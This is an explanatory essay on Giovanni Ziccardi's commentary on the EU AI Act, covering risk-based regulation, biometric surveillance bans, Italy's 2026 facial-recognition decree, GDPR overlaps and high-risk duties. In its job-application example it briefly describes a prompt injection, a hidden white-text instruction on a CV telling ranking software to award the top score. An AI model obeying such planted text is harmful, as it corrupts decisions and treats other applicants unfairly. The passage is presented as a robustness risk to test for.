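# Giovanni Ziccardi on the EU AI Act and the regulation of artificial intelligence

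## How the AI Act was made, and Ziccardi's verdict on regulating by risk (2018 to 2024)

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use the systems under their own authority. The duties become stricter as the possible harm from a use grows, a method lawyers call risk-based regulation.

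Giovanni Ziccardi is full professor of legal informatics, the study of law and computing together, at the University of Milan, where he also directs the Information Society Law Center. The university's *Department of Legal Sciences & Members* page lists his research subjects, which include AI, cybersecurity, computer crime, surveillance and hate speech, and his seat on the board of Centrico, a financial-technology, cybersecurity and AI company in the Banca Sella group. He set out his reading of the Act in "Una lettura dell'Artificial Intelligence Act", a twenty-page chapter in *Intelligenza artificiale*, edited by Basile, Biasi and colleagues (2025).

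The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Article 5 bans uses that lawmakers judged to pose an unacceptable risk, such as systems that manipulate people into behaviour that seriously harms them. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, may go on the market only if they meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency duties, so people who talk to a chatbot must be able to know that it is a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, face no particular restrictions. Ziccardi describes the same four levels but places online content filters alongside chatbots at the limited level. This is doubtful because Article 50, which contains the transparency duties, does not mention filters.

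### From the 2018 strategy to the Official Journal

Ziccardi's chapter traces the law back to 2018, when the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, adopted a strategy for AI. The strategy was meant to strengthen European industry and build an "ecosystem of trust" in which citizens and companies would accept the technology. That year the Commission also appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, made up of academics and representatives of industry and civil society. The group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. A white paper in 2020 already contained the Act's central idea, that the more a system could affect society, the more checks it should face. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021.

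Ziccardi links the demand for a law to the spread of AI, above all ChatGPT, in the two years before he wrote, and to a growing awareness that Europe depends on American and Chinese companies. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed the Act, so the chatbot cannot explain why the Commission chose to regulate by risk. It mattered in the later negotiations, when Parliament and the Council, the body of national governments, changed and extended the text. Their additions included rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT. Ziccardi's chapter does not discuss those rules, although they fit badly into the Act's four risk levels because a general-purpose model has no single use to grade for risk.

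Ziccardi says little about the negotiations. He calls them fairly heated at times and reports strong lobbying by the "few" large multinationals that produce AI, but he names no company or amendment, which makes the remark hard to check. Governments also lobbied to protect national companies. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers, a law scholar at the University of Tartu in Estonia, describes how France and Germany lobbied over the threshold at which a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). According to Ebers, the two governments wanted to keep two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below that threshold.

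Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 (Seccia, 2024). The Official Journal, where EU laws appear, published it on 12 July. Legge Zero's *L'AI Act è stato pubblicato*, an issue of an Italian newsletter on AI law, reports that it has 144 pages, with 180 recitals (numbered explanations that precede the articles), 113 articles and 13 annexes.

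Three days later, on 15 July, the Italian online newspaper Key4biz published the first part of a line-by-line commentary by Ziccardi. He also recorded a similar commentary as a series of YouTube lectures. The first lecture takes more than two hours and twenty minutes to cover the first 90 recitals, according to the newsletter Legge Zero. The newsletter recommended the series on the grounds that people who will have to apply the Act should start from the original text and not from summaries.

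### Five other ways to regulate

Ziccardi writes that critics attack the risk-based approach as rigid, hard to put into practice and likely to slow innovation. He responds by comparing it with five approaches the EU could have taken instead.

| Approach | How it would work | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Lawmakers state broad principles; developers and users interpret them | Adapts to fast technical change and weighs less on innovation | Vague, open to conflicting readings, hard to enforce |
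| Sector rules | Health, finance, public security and other fields each get their own AI rules | More precision where the stakes are high, no excessive burden elsewhere | Fragmented law and many separate regulations for a technology that cuts across sectors |
| Accountability | Developers and users bear legal responsibility and must show that they meet safety and ethical criteria | Companies can adapt their own solutions instead of following preset rules | Depends on adequate checks and penalties, and on someone being able to verify compliance |
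| Voluntary certification | Companies decide whether to seek a certificate, as with ISO standards | Encourages compliance without imposing it | Low take-up, especially among "less ethical" companies, and uneven application across Europe |
| Product safety | AI systems follow safety and conformity rules like those for medical devices or industrial machinery | Builds on a tested model and may fit AI into existing law | AI keeps changing, so static rules with fixed standards suit it badly |

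Ziccardi hedges most of the gains with "perhaps" or "probably". He uses the United States as an example of two of the approaches, general principles and sector rules, which suggests that he does not see the five as strictly separate. He says the EU was determined to avoid one of the drawbacks, fragmentation. This explains why it chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, over a directive, which each state would have had to turn into its own law.

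Ziccardi defends regulating by risk as a reasonable choice without claiming that it was the best one. Lawmakers hoped it would balance innovation with the protection of citizens, and he thinks no approach is free of problems. He grants that accountability or voluntary certification might have given more flexibility, and that sector rules might have dealt more precisely with particular uses. He also expects the risk-based approach to have limits in practice and to reduce European competitiveness somewhat. *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, from Osservatorio CPI, a research centre at the Università Cattolica in Milan, reaches a similar conclusion in harsher language. It calls the Act's text long, tortuous and very hard to interpret, but concedes that it was perhaps difficult to do otherwise with so elusive a subject.

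Ziccardi's judgment that every option has drawbacks is nearly impossible to refute, but his appeal to experience can be tested. The EU had already used a risk-based approach in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on personal data, and he writes that it had borne "discreti frutti" (fairly good results) there. He gives no figures on compliance, complaints or fines to support this. The two laws also handle risk differently. Under the GDPR, the organisation that processes the data must assess the risk of its own processing, and carry out a fuller assessment where the risk looks high. The AI Act mostly decides in advance which uses are high-risk by listing them. The GDPR also contains an explicit principle of accountability, which requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. That is very close to the third approach in Ziccardi's own comparison. If the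 GDPR has worked fairly well, this is at least partly due to an approach that he presents as an alternative to regulating by risk.

### The product-safety law inside the Act

The fifth alternative, the product-safety approach, raises a larger difficulty because the EU partly adopted it. AgID (2026), Italy's agency for digital government, places the Act within the New Legislative Framework, the common EU product rules that already cover machinery and medical devices. Ziccardi gives those same two examples of the product-safety approach.

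According to Baldini (2025), the law treats an AI system like any other product and sets essential requirements for it. The manufacturer checks the system against those requirements through a standardised procedure. In most cases it certifies its own work, and an outside body is involved only in limited cases. If the system passes, the manufacturer may put the CE mark on it and sell it in every member state. National market-surveillance authorities monitor the systems on sale. Elisabetta Stringhi, an official at the Italian data protection authority and a research fellow at the centre that Ziccardi directs, reads the Act in a similar way. In the journal issue that Peluso (2024) introduced, she calls it a hybrid because it classifies uses by risk but takes much of the rest from EU product-surveillance law.

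Ziccardi's objection to product safety therefore applies to the Act as passed. If AI changes too quickly for fixed standards, that is a weakness in any law that relies on conformity checks and technical standards. The Act partly addresses this problem. Providers of high-risk systems must keep managing risks throughout the system's life, and a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. European standards bodies can revise their standards, and the Commission can amend parts of the law without a full legislative procedure. The drafters had plainly seen the problem, but whether these tools keep pace with the technology will depend on how they work in practice.

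The Act also draws on the other alternatives. Annex III lists high-risk uses by area, such as employment and education. Providers have to document that they comply, as under an accountability model. Following the harmonised standards is voluntary, but gives a provider a presumption of conformity. The recitals contain general principles. Ziccardi's comparison is useful for sorting these elements, but less useful for describing the decision lawmakers faced, since they never had to choose one approach and drop the rest.

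### Ebers's objection: a list of uses is not a measure of risk

Ebers agrees with Ziccardi that risk is the right basis for regulating AI, but objects that important parts of the Act do not follow it. Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, yet the Act mostly classifies systems by whether their use appears on a list. A tool that only finds duplicate entries in a dataset can fall under Annex III because of the sector in which an organisation uses it. Its provider may claim an exemption under Article 6(3), but has to document the case for it. The Act excludes military AI altogether, and most of its rules do not apply to self-driving cars or aircraft.

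Ebers traces the lists to political bargaining. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Article 7 sets criteria for changing Annex III, yet no official document explains how they were applied to the original eight areas. Parliament and the Council then proposed further bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. He sees the same flaw in the threshold of 10^25 operations, because a model trained with less computation can be just as risky. He concludes that the supposedly risk-based design is "largely arbitrary".

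Ebers also finds that the Act does not properly weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Some opaque neural networks, for example, are more accurate than systems whose reasoning people can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that the benefit of a device using such a network outweighs the risk. The AI Act applies to many of the same devices, but Ebers finds it unclear whether manufacturers can make the same case under the Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, publicised the study and warned lawmakers elsewhere not to copy the Act without careful thought.

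Ebers thinks the Commission can repair much of this by issuing guidelines on what counts as high-risk and by adding, changing or removing uses in Annex III. Several duties already scale with the danger. Article 14, for example, requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of its use. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* is more favourable on this point and cites biometric identification in public spaces and AI in critical infrastructure as cases where the severity of the risk triggers stricter controls.

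Unlike individual assessment, the list in Annex III also lets a company see, before it spends money on a product, whether the strict duties are likely to apply. If the law let providers grade their own systems, they would have the most to gain from a low grade, and authorities would have to recheck the systems one by one. The list does misclassify some harmless tools, but Article 6(3) exempts at least some of them. Many of the uses lawmakers were regulating had barely begun, so waiting for good statistics on harm would have meant letting the harm happen first.

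Two of Ebers's criticisms are also hard to reconcile for uses that threaten rights. He argues that fundamental rights do not fit a scale of risk, because an action either violates a right or does not, and he faults the Act for failing to weigh risks against benefits. But if a right is not negotiable, a benefit elsewhere cannot justify violating it, and a flat ban is the natural form for the rule.

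The complaint about reasons is harder to answer, because the Commission could have explained, even with thin evidence, why these eight areas went on the list and others did not, and it still could. Ziccardi treats the rigidity that critics complain of as a drawback of regulating by risk. More precisely, it comes largely from the decision to fix the risk in lists.

### The ethical principles and Recital 27

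Ziccardi sees an ethical foundation in the Act as well as a regulatory technique. In his account, the High-Level Expert Group held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and technically robust, and set out four principles within that framework. He finds a counterpart to each principle in the Act.

Respect for human autonomy means AI should support people's decisions without replacing or manipulating them. Ziccardi connects this principle with the transparency duties and the safeguards against deceptive manipulation, particularly where a system personalises its content or recognises emotions. He sees the prevention of harm in the risk levels, with bans at the highest level and, below it, conformity assessments before a system may be used in health care, transport or justice. He links fairness to transparency and auditing duties in employment, credit and education. His fourth principle,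 transparency, becomes requirements for technical documentation, traceability and explainable decisions, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

The match holds in outline, but some of the links are looser than he suggests. The 2019 guidelines call the fourth principle "explicability". Ziccardi divides it into four parts: whether people can follow the relation between input and output, whether they can inspect the inner workings, whether the system can give coherent reasons, and whether similar inputs yield similar results. Article 13 requires only that a high-risk system be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, so a fairly opaque model with good instructions might pass. On fairness, he writes that the duties ensure decisions free of systematic discrimination. But Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias and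 take measures against it, which is a duty of care and does not guarantee the outcome. On autonomy, he does not mention the duty of human oversight in Article 14, which may be the closest link of all.

Recital 27 is the only passage that Ziccardi quotes at length. It lists the seven more concrete requirements that the expert group derived from its four principles: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The recital describes them as non-binding, but Ziccardi says they entered the Act "indirectly", through binding articles.

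In EU law a recital helps to interpret an article but creates no duty of its own, and since the *Nilsson* judgment of 1998 the Court of Justice has held that nobody can rely on one to depart from the articles. Recital 27 is cautiously worded even for a recital. It leaves the binding requirements unchanged, asks designers to apply the principles "where possible", and offers them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. It is good evidence that the drafters had the guidelines in mind, and a court could use it to interpret an open word in an article, such as the "sufficiently" transparent of Article 13. But no authority could fine a company solely for breaching one of the seven principles.

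"Indirectly" is therefore a fair word if it describes influence rather than legal force, but the influence varies by principle. EU product law already requires risk management, technical documentation and robustness from manufacturers, so the Act might well have included those duties without the expert group. Human oversight and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine draw less on product law, so they support Ziccardi's claim better. Environmental well-being is weak evidence for it, because the Act sets no separate requirement for it among the duties on high-risk systems and Article 95 leaves it largely to voluntary codes.

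Ziccardi goes further, writing that the European model puts fundamental rights at the centre, unlike others that concentrate on the economy and security. Ebers points out that the EU has no general power to harmonise national laws in order to protect human rights. The Act therefore rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which exists to remove barriers to trade. An Italian article of September 2024, *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, questions the Act's claim to be human-centred because the Act contains no right to go to court and no provision for challenging the decisions of a market-surveillance authority. Parliament included such a remedy in its 2023 amendments, but the final text does not contain it. A person who wants a judge to review an authority's decision has to rely on the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

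## The first rules to apply: biometric surveillance, data protection and AI literacy (from February 2025)

The first rules of the AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025, six months after the Act came into force. They include the bans on certain AI practices in Article 5 and the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which requires organisations to ensure that the people who run AI systems for them know enough about the technology.

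Article 5, as it stood on that date, contains eight bans. Two cover harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty. Others cover social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predictions of crime based only on a person's profile, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The last concerns police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places.

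The lawyer Enrico Pelino, in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni*, finds the list short and full of gaps. His example is emotion recognition. Recital 44 acknowledges that these systems have limited reliability, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, yet the ban covers only work and education. In other settings, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but lawful. The recital justifies the narrower ban on the grounds that employees and pupils are in a weaker position than the organisation watching them. But a system that misreads a pupil's face will also misread a customer's, so its unreliability is a reason for a wider ban than the one lawmakers passed.

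### When police may identify people live

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. Unlocking a phone with a face does not count, because the phone only checks that one person is who they claim to be. Identification is "real-time" if the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. Under the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place.

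The ban applies to police, and to anyone acting on their behalf, in places open to the public such as streets, stations and stadiums. It has three exceptions. Police may search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. They may act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also locate or identify a suspect in a serious crime listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

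Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although in an emergency they can register it later. The exceptions also depend on national law, so the ban is complete in any member state that has not legislated for them.

Identifying someone after the event, for example by comparing a suspect's face with recorded footage, falls under Article 26 and the rules for high-risk systems, which did not begin to apply in February 2025.

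| | Real-time identification | Identification after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Banned for police in public places, with three exceptions | Lawful as a high-risk use |
| Who authorises it | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| When police must ask | Before use; within 24 hours in an urgent case | Before use or within 48 hours |
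| Main limit | A specific person, and a set time and area | A specific offence; no untargeted use |
| Notable gap | Does not cover private companies acting for themselves | No authorisation for the first identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime |

In both cases, police must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses, and nobody may use a match alone to justify a decision that harms a person.

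The GDPR restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, whoever does it, so the AI Act's gap for private companies is smaller than it looks. *Riconoscimento facciale* (Bottari and Currao, 2026) examines a case from Milan's Linate airport, where the Italian data protection authority banned a scheme that let passengers board by showing their faces. Article 5 of the AI Act did not apply because the airport was not doing police work.

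### Ziccardi on surveillance, 2015 and 2025

Ziccardi was writing about surveillance long before the Act. *Prigionieri nella rete?* (Campanelli, 2015) reviews his book *Internet, controllo e libertà*, which appeared after Edward Snowden revealed American and British mass surveillance programmes. The book describes the information society in terms of surveillance, control, secrecy and transparency. Drawing on the American legal scholar Yochai Benkler, Ziccardi warned of an "extra-legal" partnership in which governments get round constitutional limits by relying on technology companies, which those limits do not bind. He also argued that better laws and technology would not be enough while most people saw no value in anonymity and kept using tools made to track them.

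Campanelli thought the book added no new facts and was useful mainly for putting known facts in a legal framework. He also found that it focused more on privacy than on inequalities of power online.

Article 5 partly addresses the 2015 warning. Its ban covers companies that identify people at the request of the police, but those that do so for their own purposes are subject only to the GDPR and other general law.

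Ziccardi's 2025 chapter, in the volume edited by Basile and colleagues, deals with biometrics only briefly. He gives "indiscriminate" real-time biometric surveillance in public places as an example of a banned use. This description is too narrow, because police may not identify people live even when looking for a single named person, unless an exception applies. It is also too wide, because the ban covers only law enforcement. Ziccardi does not discuss the exceptions or the authorisation procedure, which determine how much the ban restricts police in practice.

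He also writes that the Act makes sure people always know when they are interacting with AI, especially in areas such as biometric surveillance. This overstates Article 50, which requires notice of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups) but not of biometric identification. The article also exempts systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crime.

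Ziccardi writes in his chapter that China's strict rules on facial recognition serve social control more than individual rights, and that the state uses AI heavily for surveillance. Chinese rules that took effect in June 2025 partly qualify the first point, because they protect individuals by requiring companies to offer people another way to prove their identity. But they still allow facial recognition cameras in public places for public security, so his description of the state's own use remains accurate.

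### The AI Act and the GDPR

Ziccardi sees a link between the AI Act and the GDPR beyond their shared reliance on risk. He says the AI Act's chatbot notice recalls the *informativa*, the privacy notice familiar from data protection law. He considers the chatbot notice duty fairly easy to meet with a clear message on the screen.

The resemblance is mostly in form. A single sentence can satisfy Article 50, while a privacy notice under Article 13 of the GDPR must state who is collecting the data, for what purpose and on what legal basis, who will receive them, how long the organisation will keep them and what rights the person has. Pelino calls the Act's information duties "very basic", and on this comparison he is right. A company with a customer-service chatbot will normally need both notices, because Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact.

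Pelino's larger objection in *Fiducia nelle istituzioni* is that the AI Act gives individuals fewer rights than the GDPR and is in some respects a step backwards. The GDPR lists many rights in Articles 12 to 22, adds rights to complain and to go to court in Articles 77 to 79, and provides for compensation in Article 82. He counts only two rights in the AI Act, a right to complain to a market-surveillance authority (Article 85) and, for some people, a right to an explanation (Article 86).

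Pelino objects that Article 85 treats a person's complaint like a report of a faulty product. The GDPR lets people go to court if the data protection authority doesn't update them within three months. Article 85 sets no such limit and does not entitle the person to hear the outcome. He also sees no clear provision for complaints by groups, but the wording is broader than he allows, since "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. That includes an association or a trade union. The complainant does not have to be the victim, whereas under Article 77 of the GDPR people complain about the use of their own data.

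Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Pelino points out that the right covers only the uses in Annex III, that people can exercise it only against the deployer, and that the final text left out Parliament's proposal to include the input data. He doubts that the right adds anything to the GDPR, whose rules on automated decisions apply at every level of risk.

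Article 86 adds something to the GDPR in at least one kind of case. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant after reading a ranking produced by software. The GDPR's special rules cover decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so the employer can answer that a person decided. Article 86 has no such condition. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the difference in its 2023 *Schufa* judgment, which treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relies heavily on it. But an employer who gives the ranking only some weight could still escape the GDPR rule.

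Pelino has the better argument on fully automated decisions. In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The GDPR also gives people a right to contest such decisions, which Article 86 does not. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide an explanation, which suggests that lawmakers meant it to fill gaps.

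The objection is therefore sound as a comparison of the two texts, but it does not show that people lost rights in 2024, because everyone kept the GDPR's protection. Pelino accepts that lawyers can often find a remedy in other laws, but he sees the need to look elsewhere as the failure. His criticism is strongest on compensation, because the AI Act contains no rule on damages and discrimination by an algorithm is hard for a victim to prove. An EU directive on AI liability might have helped, but it was already stalled when Pelino wrote, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Italy has since acted on its own with a new legislative decree that, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), presumes in civil cases that a breach of the rules caused the damage.

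### AI literacy and the University of Milan's charter

Article 4, in the version that began to apply in February 2025, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. They must consider what those people already know, where the system will be used, and whom it will affect. The article does not require a specific course or certificate.

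Ziccardi uses his own university's ten-point charter as an example of how an institution can put this and other duties into practice. He calls it an interesting blend of ethical, legal and technical principles with common sense. The University of Milan's governing bodies approved the text, *Governare l'Intelligenza Artificiale in Ateneo* (2025), on 17 December 2024, and it applied from that day. The university presented it on 3 February 2025, the day after Article 4 took effect.

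The first point is a promise of free training so that the whole university uses AI reliably and responsibly by 2030. In its press release, the Università degli Studi di Milano (2025) added a staff programme starting in 2025 and, from 2026/27, AI training with a digital certificate for all graduating students. The plan for students goes beyond Article 4, which does not cover them when they study for themselves. The 2030 target does not postpone the university's legal duty towards staff who use AI in their jobs, because that duty already applied.

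A concrete case makes the charter's other rules easier to judge. A member of the student office wants to find out why students drop out. She has a spreadsheet with 300 names, student numbers, exam results and notes on disability support, and she plans to paste it into a free chatbot that the university has not approved.

She can't paste anything yet, because an unapproved tool first needs an assessment by the Ethics Committee, by a special commission or under specific regulations. She also has to limit the data to what the task requires. An analysis of drop-out rates doesn't need names or student numbers, and totals for each course might be enough. Removing the names does not necessarily make the records anonymous. In a small course, exam results and a note about a disability can still identify a student, and the GDPR would still apply.

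The disability notes are a further problem because the charter forbids staff to enter "sensitive" personal data into AI systems unless this is strictly necessary for their work, and even then the university must carry out a preliminary assessment. The charter does not define "sensitive". If the word has its usual data protection meaning, it covers health data but not exam results, which fall only under the general rules on necessity and approved tools. If she goes ahead with permission, she must declare which data and tool she used and what she asked the chatbot.

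A quicker option for her may be Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which all staff can already use for tasks such as quick translations and simple texts, according to the university's staff guidelines, the *Linee guida per un uso vantaggioso dell'AI nelle attività amministrative*. Switching to it would avoid the use of an unapproved tool, but it would not settle whether she may enter health data, and the guidelines' examples are very different from student records.

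The case supports Ziccardi's view that the charter turns legal principles into usable instructions. But the limits she faces come mostly from data protection rules, and many of them would have applied before the AI Act existed. The charter also has weak points that he does not mention. According to its preamble, the aim is not to bind people, but its last lines require the whole academic community to comply. It sets no penalty and no deadline for assessing a tool. If an assessment takes months, some staff will probably use the free chatbot anyway without declaring it.

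Ziccardi attributes the charter to the university's working group on AI. The University of Milan lists him in its "AI-driven University" group as a permanent member of the Ethics Committee, one of the bodies that may assess unapproved tools. He is therefore closer to the charter than an outside reviewer, and his favourable account should be read with that in mind, although the listing does not establish that he helped to draft the charter.

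### Italy's police decree of 2026

The exceptions in Article 5 depend on national law, so Italian police needed a statute before they could use live facial recognition. In 2021, the data protection authority had already refused to approve SARI Real Time, an interior ministry system for live face matching, because it lacked a legal basis. Law 132 of 2025 delegated the task of writing the statute to the government, which sent a draft legislative decree to parliament in 2026.

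The draft provided for 15-day authorisations and covered both live identification for prevention and identification after a crime. Its rules on storage were the most controversial. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, objected that the draft let the authorities keep, for seven days, the faces of everyone at public events, including concerts, football matches and political marches. He argued that the government was evading the ban on mass surveillance by collecting everyone's face first and switching on recognition only after a crime. He also warned that software which groups faces by similarity could in effect sort people by ethnicity or gender, even if nobody intended it.

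Brozzetti, a professor at Luiss University in Rome, took the opposite view in Il Foglio's *There are no concerns for democracy regarding AI-powered facial recognition* (2026). He denied that the collection was indiscriminate, called the storage periods reasonable and argued that images alone are not biometric data.

Brozzetti is right that, under the GDPR, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify a person. The seven-day limit is also not new. Italian law has applied it to municipal security cameras since 2009. But an image of a recognisable person is still personal data, and the police would keep these images so that they could search them by face. Padella overstates what the AI Act forbids. The Act contains no general ban on mass surveillance, and storing footage is not the same as scraping it to build a recognition database.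 The stronger objection is that data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights require the state to show that recording a whole crowd is necessary and proportionate. Ziccardi's chapter predates the decree, and his summary of the ban covers only real-time surveillance, not a system that records everyone and identifies some of them later.

One written submission to the Chamber of Deputies in July 2026 warned that a conflict with the AI Act would also be a constitutional problem, because Law 132 required the decree to be consistent with the Act. Another asked for an explicit ban on putting police or biometric data into AI models meant for other uses, and argued that universities and companies pursuing their own research could not count as mere processors of the data. Piero De Luca of the opposition Democratic Party complained of a "barracks" atmosphere, according to La Repubblica's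 *Riconoscimento facciale, maggioranza divisa*. Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, prepared a critical opinion but backed down at the insistence of Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party.

Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, reported on 31 July that the EU had reminded Italy of the three exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification.

The coalition's case rested on security. Earlier in the government's term, Maurizio Gasparri, a vice-president of the Senate, had backed the interior minister's plan for facial recognition in public places, beginning in Rome, Milan and Naples. Blitz quotidiano's *Riconoscimento facciale e AI, Gasparri* quotes him supporting its use to control stations and other high-risk areas. This is an argument for having the technology, but it does not by itself justify keeping images of everyone at a concert or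 a march.

The government approved an amended decree on 4 August (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). Its safeguards include checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, no permanent biometric archive, and deletion of the images after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). According to Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026), the decree also strengthens the role of the data protection authority and tightens the limits on police use, but leaves the basic design for facial recognition unchanged.

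The decree is now law as Legislative Decree 160/2026, and according to NT+ Diritto its rules apply from 30 September 2026. It permits real-time identification when a judicial authority authorises it, which meets the Act's requirement on who must decide. The seven-day storage can still be challenged. An Italian court that finds a conflict with directly applicable EU law can refuse to apply the national rule or refer the question to the Court of Justice.

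## What high-risk systems must do, and how hard Ziccardi thinks it is

AI systems that Article 5 does not ban may still be high-risk, in which case the Act sets detailed duties for them. In the fourth part of his chapter in the volume edited by Basile and colleagues, Ziccardi covers five of these duties and rates the difficulty of each. He does not give article numbers, but the duties correspond to Articles 9, 11, 13, 14 and 15.

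| Duty | What the Act demands | Ziccardi's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Potentially hard: it takes a strategy, trained staff and advanced monitoring tools |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Show authorities how the system complies, before it goes on the market, and keep the documents up to date | Technically complex, but manageable if the company builds audits and certification into its work |
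| Transparency (Article 13) | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and supply clear instructions | Technically simple, but hard to communicate well to end users |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it | The most complex duty in the Act |
| Robustness and security (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and withstand errors and attacks | Highly technical, and possibly very costly in time and investment |

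Ziccardi presents most of these ratings as his own opinion and cites no costs or company experience. He had little to cite, because the duties do not apply to the uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. He considers each duty demanding but achievable, whereas Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive.

### The four parts of explainability

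Ziccardi argues that lawyers also need to understand explainability, the ability to show how and why an AI system reaches a decision. He divides it into four parts: interpretability (following the path from input to output), transparency (inspecting the inner workings, such as the weights a model learned in training), justifiability (giving coherent reasons) and reproducibility (getting similar results from similar data). A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, is easier to interpret than a deep neural network.

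A system can have one of these qualities without the others. A recruiter with full access to a neural network's weights would learn almost nothing about why one applicant was ranked 600th. A system can also give a coherent reason that played no part in its calculation, or produce the same unfair result every time.

The transparency duty in Article 13 draws mainly on interpretability. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical means of explaining its output and to help deployers interpret it. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques directly to both requirements. Other parts of explainability matter more elsewhere in the Act. Authorities learn about the system's inner workings from the technical documentation, and Article 15 requires consistent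 performance. A person who wants reasons for a decision must rely on the right to an explanation in Article 86.

Ziccardi describes a broader transparency duty than Article 13 imposes. He writes that users must receive detailed explanations of how and why the system took a particular decision, in accessible language and with graphics. If the law required that, the duty would not be technically simple for a deep neural network, which he describes as hard to interpret. His rating of the duty as technically simple fits the actual article better, since much of the work is writing good instructions. But the provider must first do technical testing to measure the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

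### An example: software that ranks 1,000 job applications

Suppose an employer buys software that scores and ranks 1,000 applications for a job. Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The provider cannot claim Article 6(3)'s exemption for harmless tools, because scoring people on their personal qualities is profiling. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk under the amended law, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

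While managing risks under Article 9, the provider might find that the software marks down applicants with a career break, which would hurt many mothers. The provider would have to reduce that risk and test the software against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It would also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter reading only the top 50 applications and rejecting the rest.

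The technical documentation would record how the software calculates scores, what data it was trained on and what the provider did about career breaks. In the instructions, the provider would tell the employer how accurate the scores are and whether they are less reliable for some applicants, such as those with foreign qualifications. For human oversight, a recruiter must be able to understand a score, disregard it and stop the software.

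Robustness matters because applicants have a reason to cheat. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text on a CV, telling the software to award the top score. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their output, so the provider would have to test for this trick and later variations. In this case, Ziccardi seems right that the duty is technical and expensive.

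### What it costs to check the ranking

An invented example helps to test his claim that human oversight is the most complex duty. Suppose a recruiter costs €30 an hour and needs six minutes to read an application and check its score. Reviewing all 1,000 applications takes 100 hours and costs €3,000, which saves the employer nothing if reading them without the software would have taken just as long. Reviewing a random sample of 100 takes 10 hours and costs €300.

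If the software has wrongly ranked 40 good applicants too low to get an interview, the sample will contain about four of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is only about 1%. The recruiter will almost certainly come across the fault, but about 36 others will remain ranked too low. If the fault affects only five applicants, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them.

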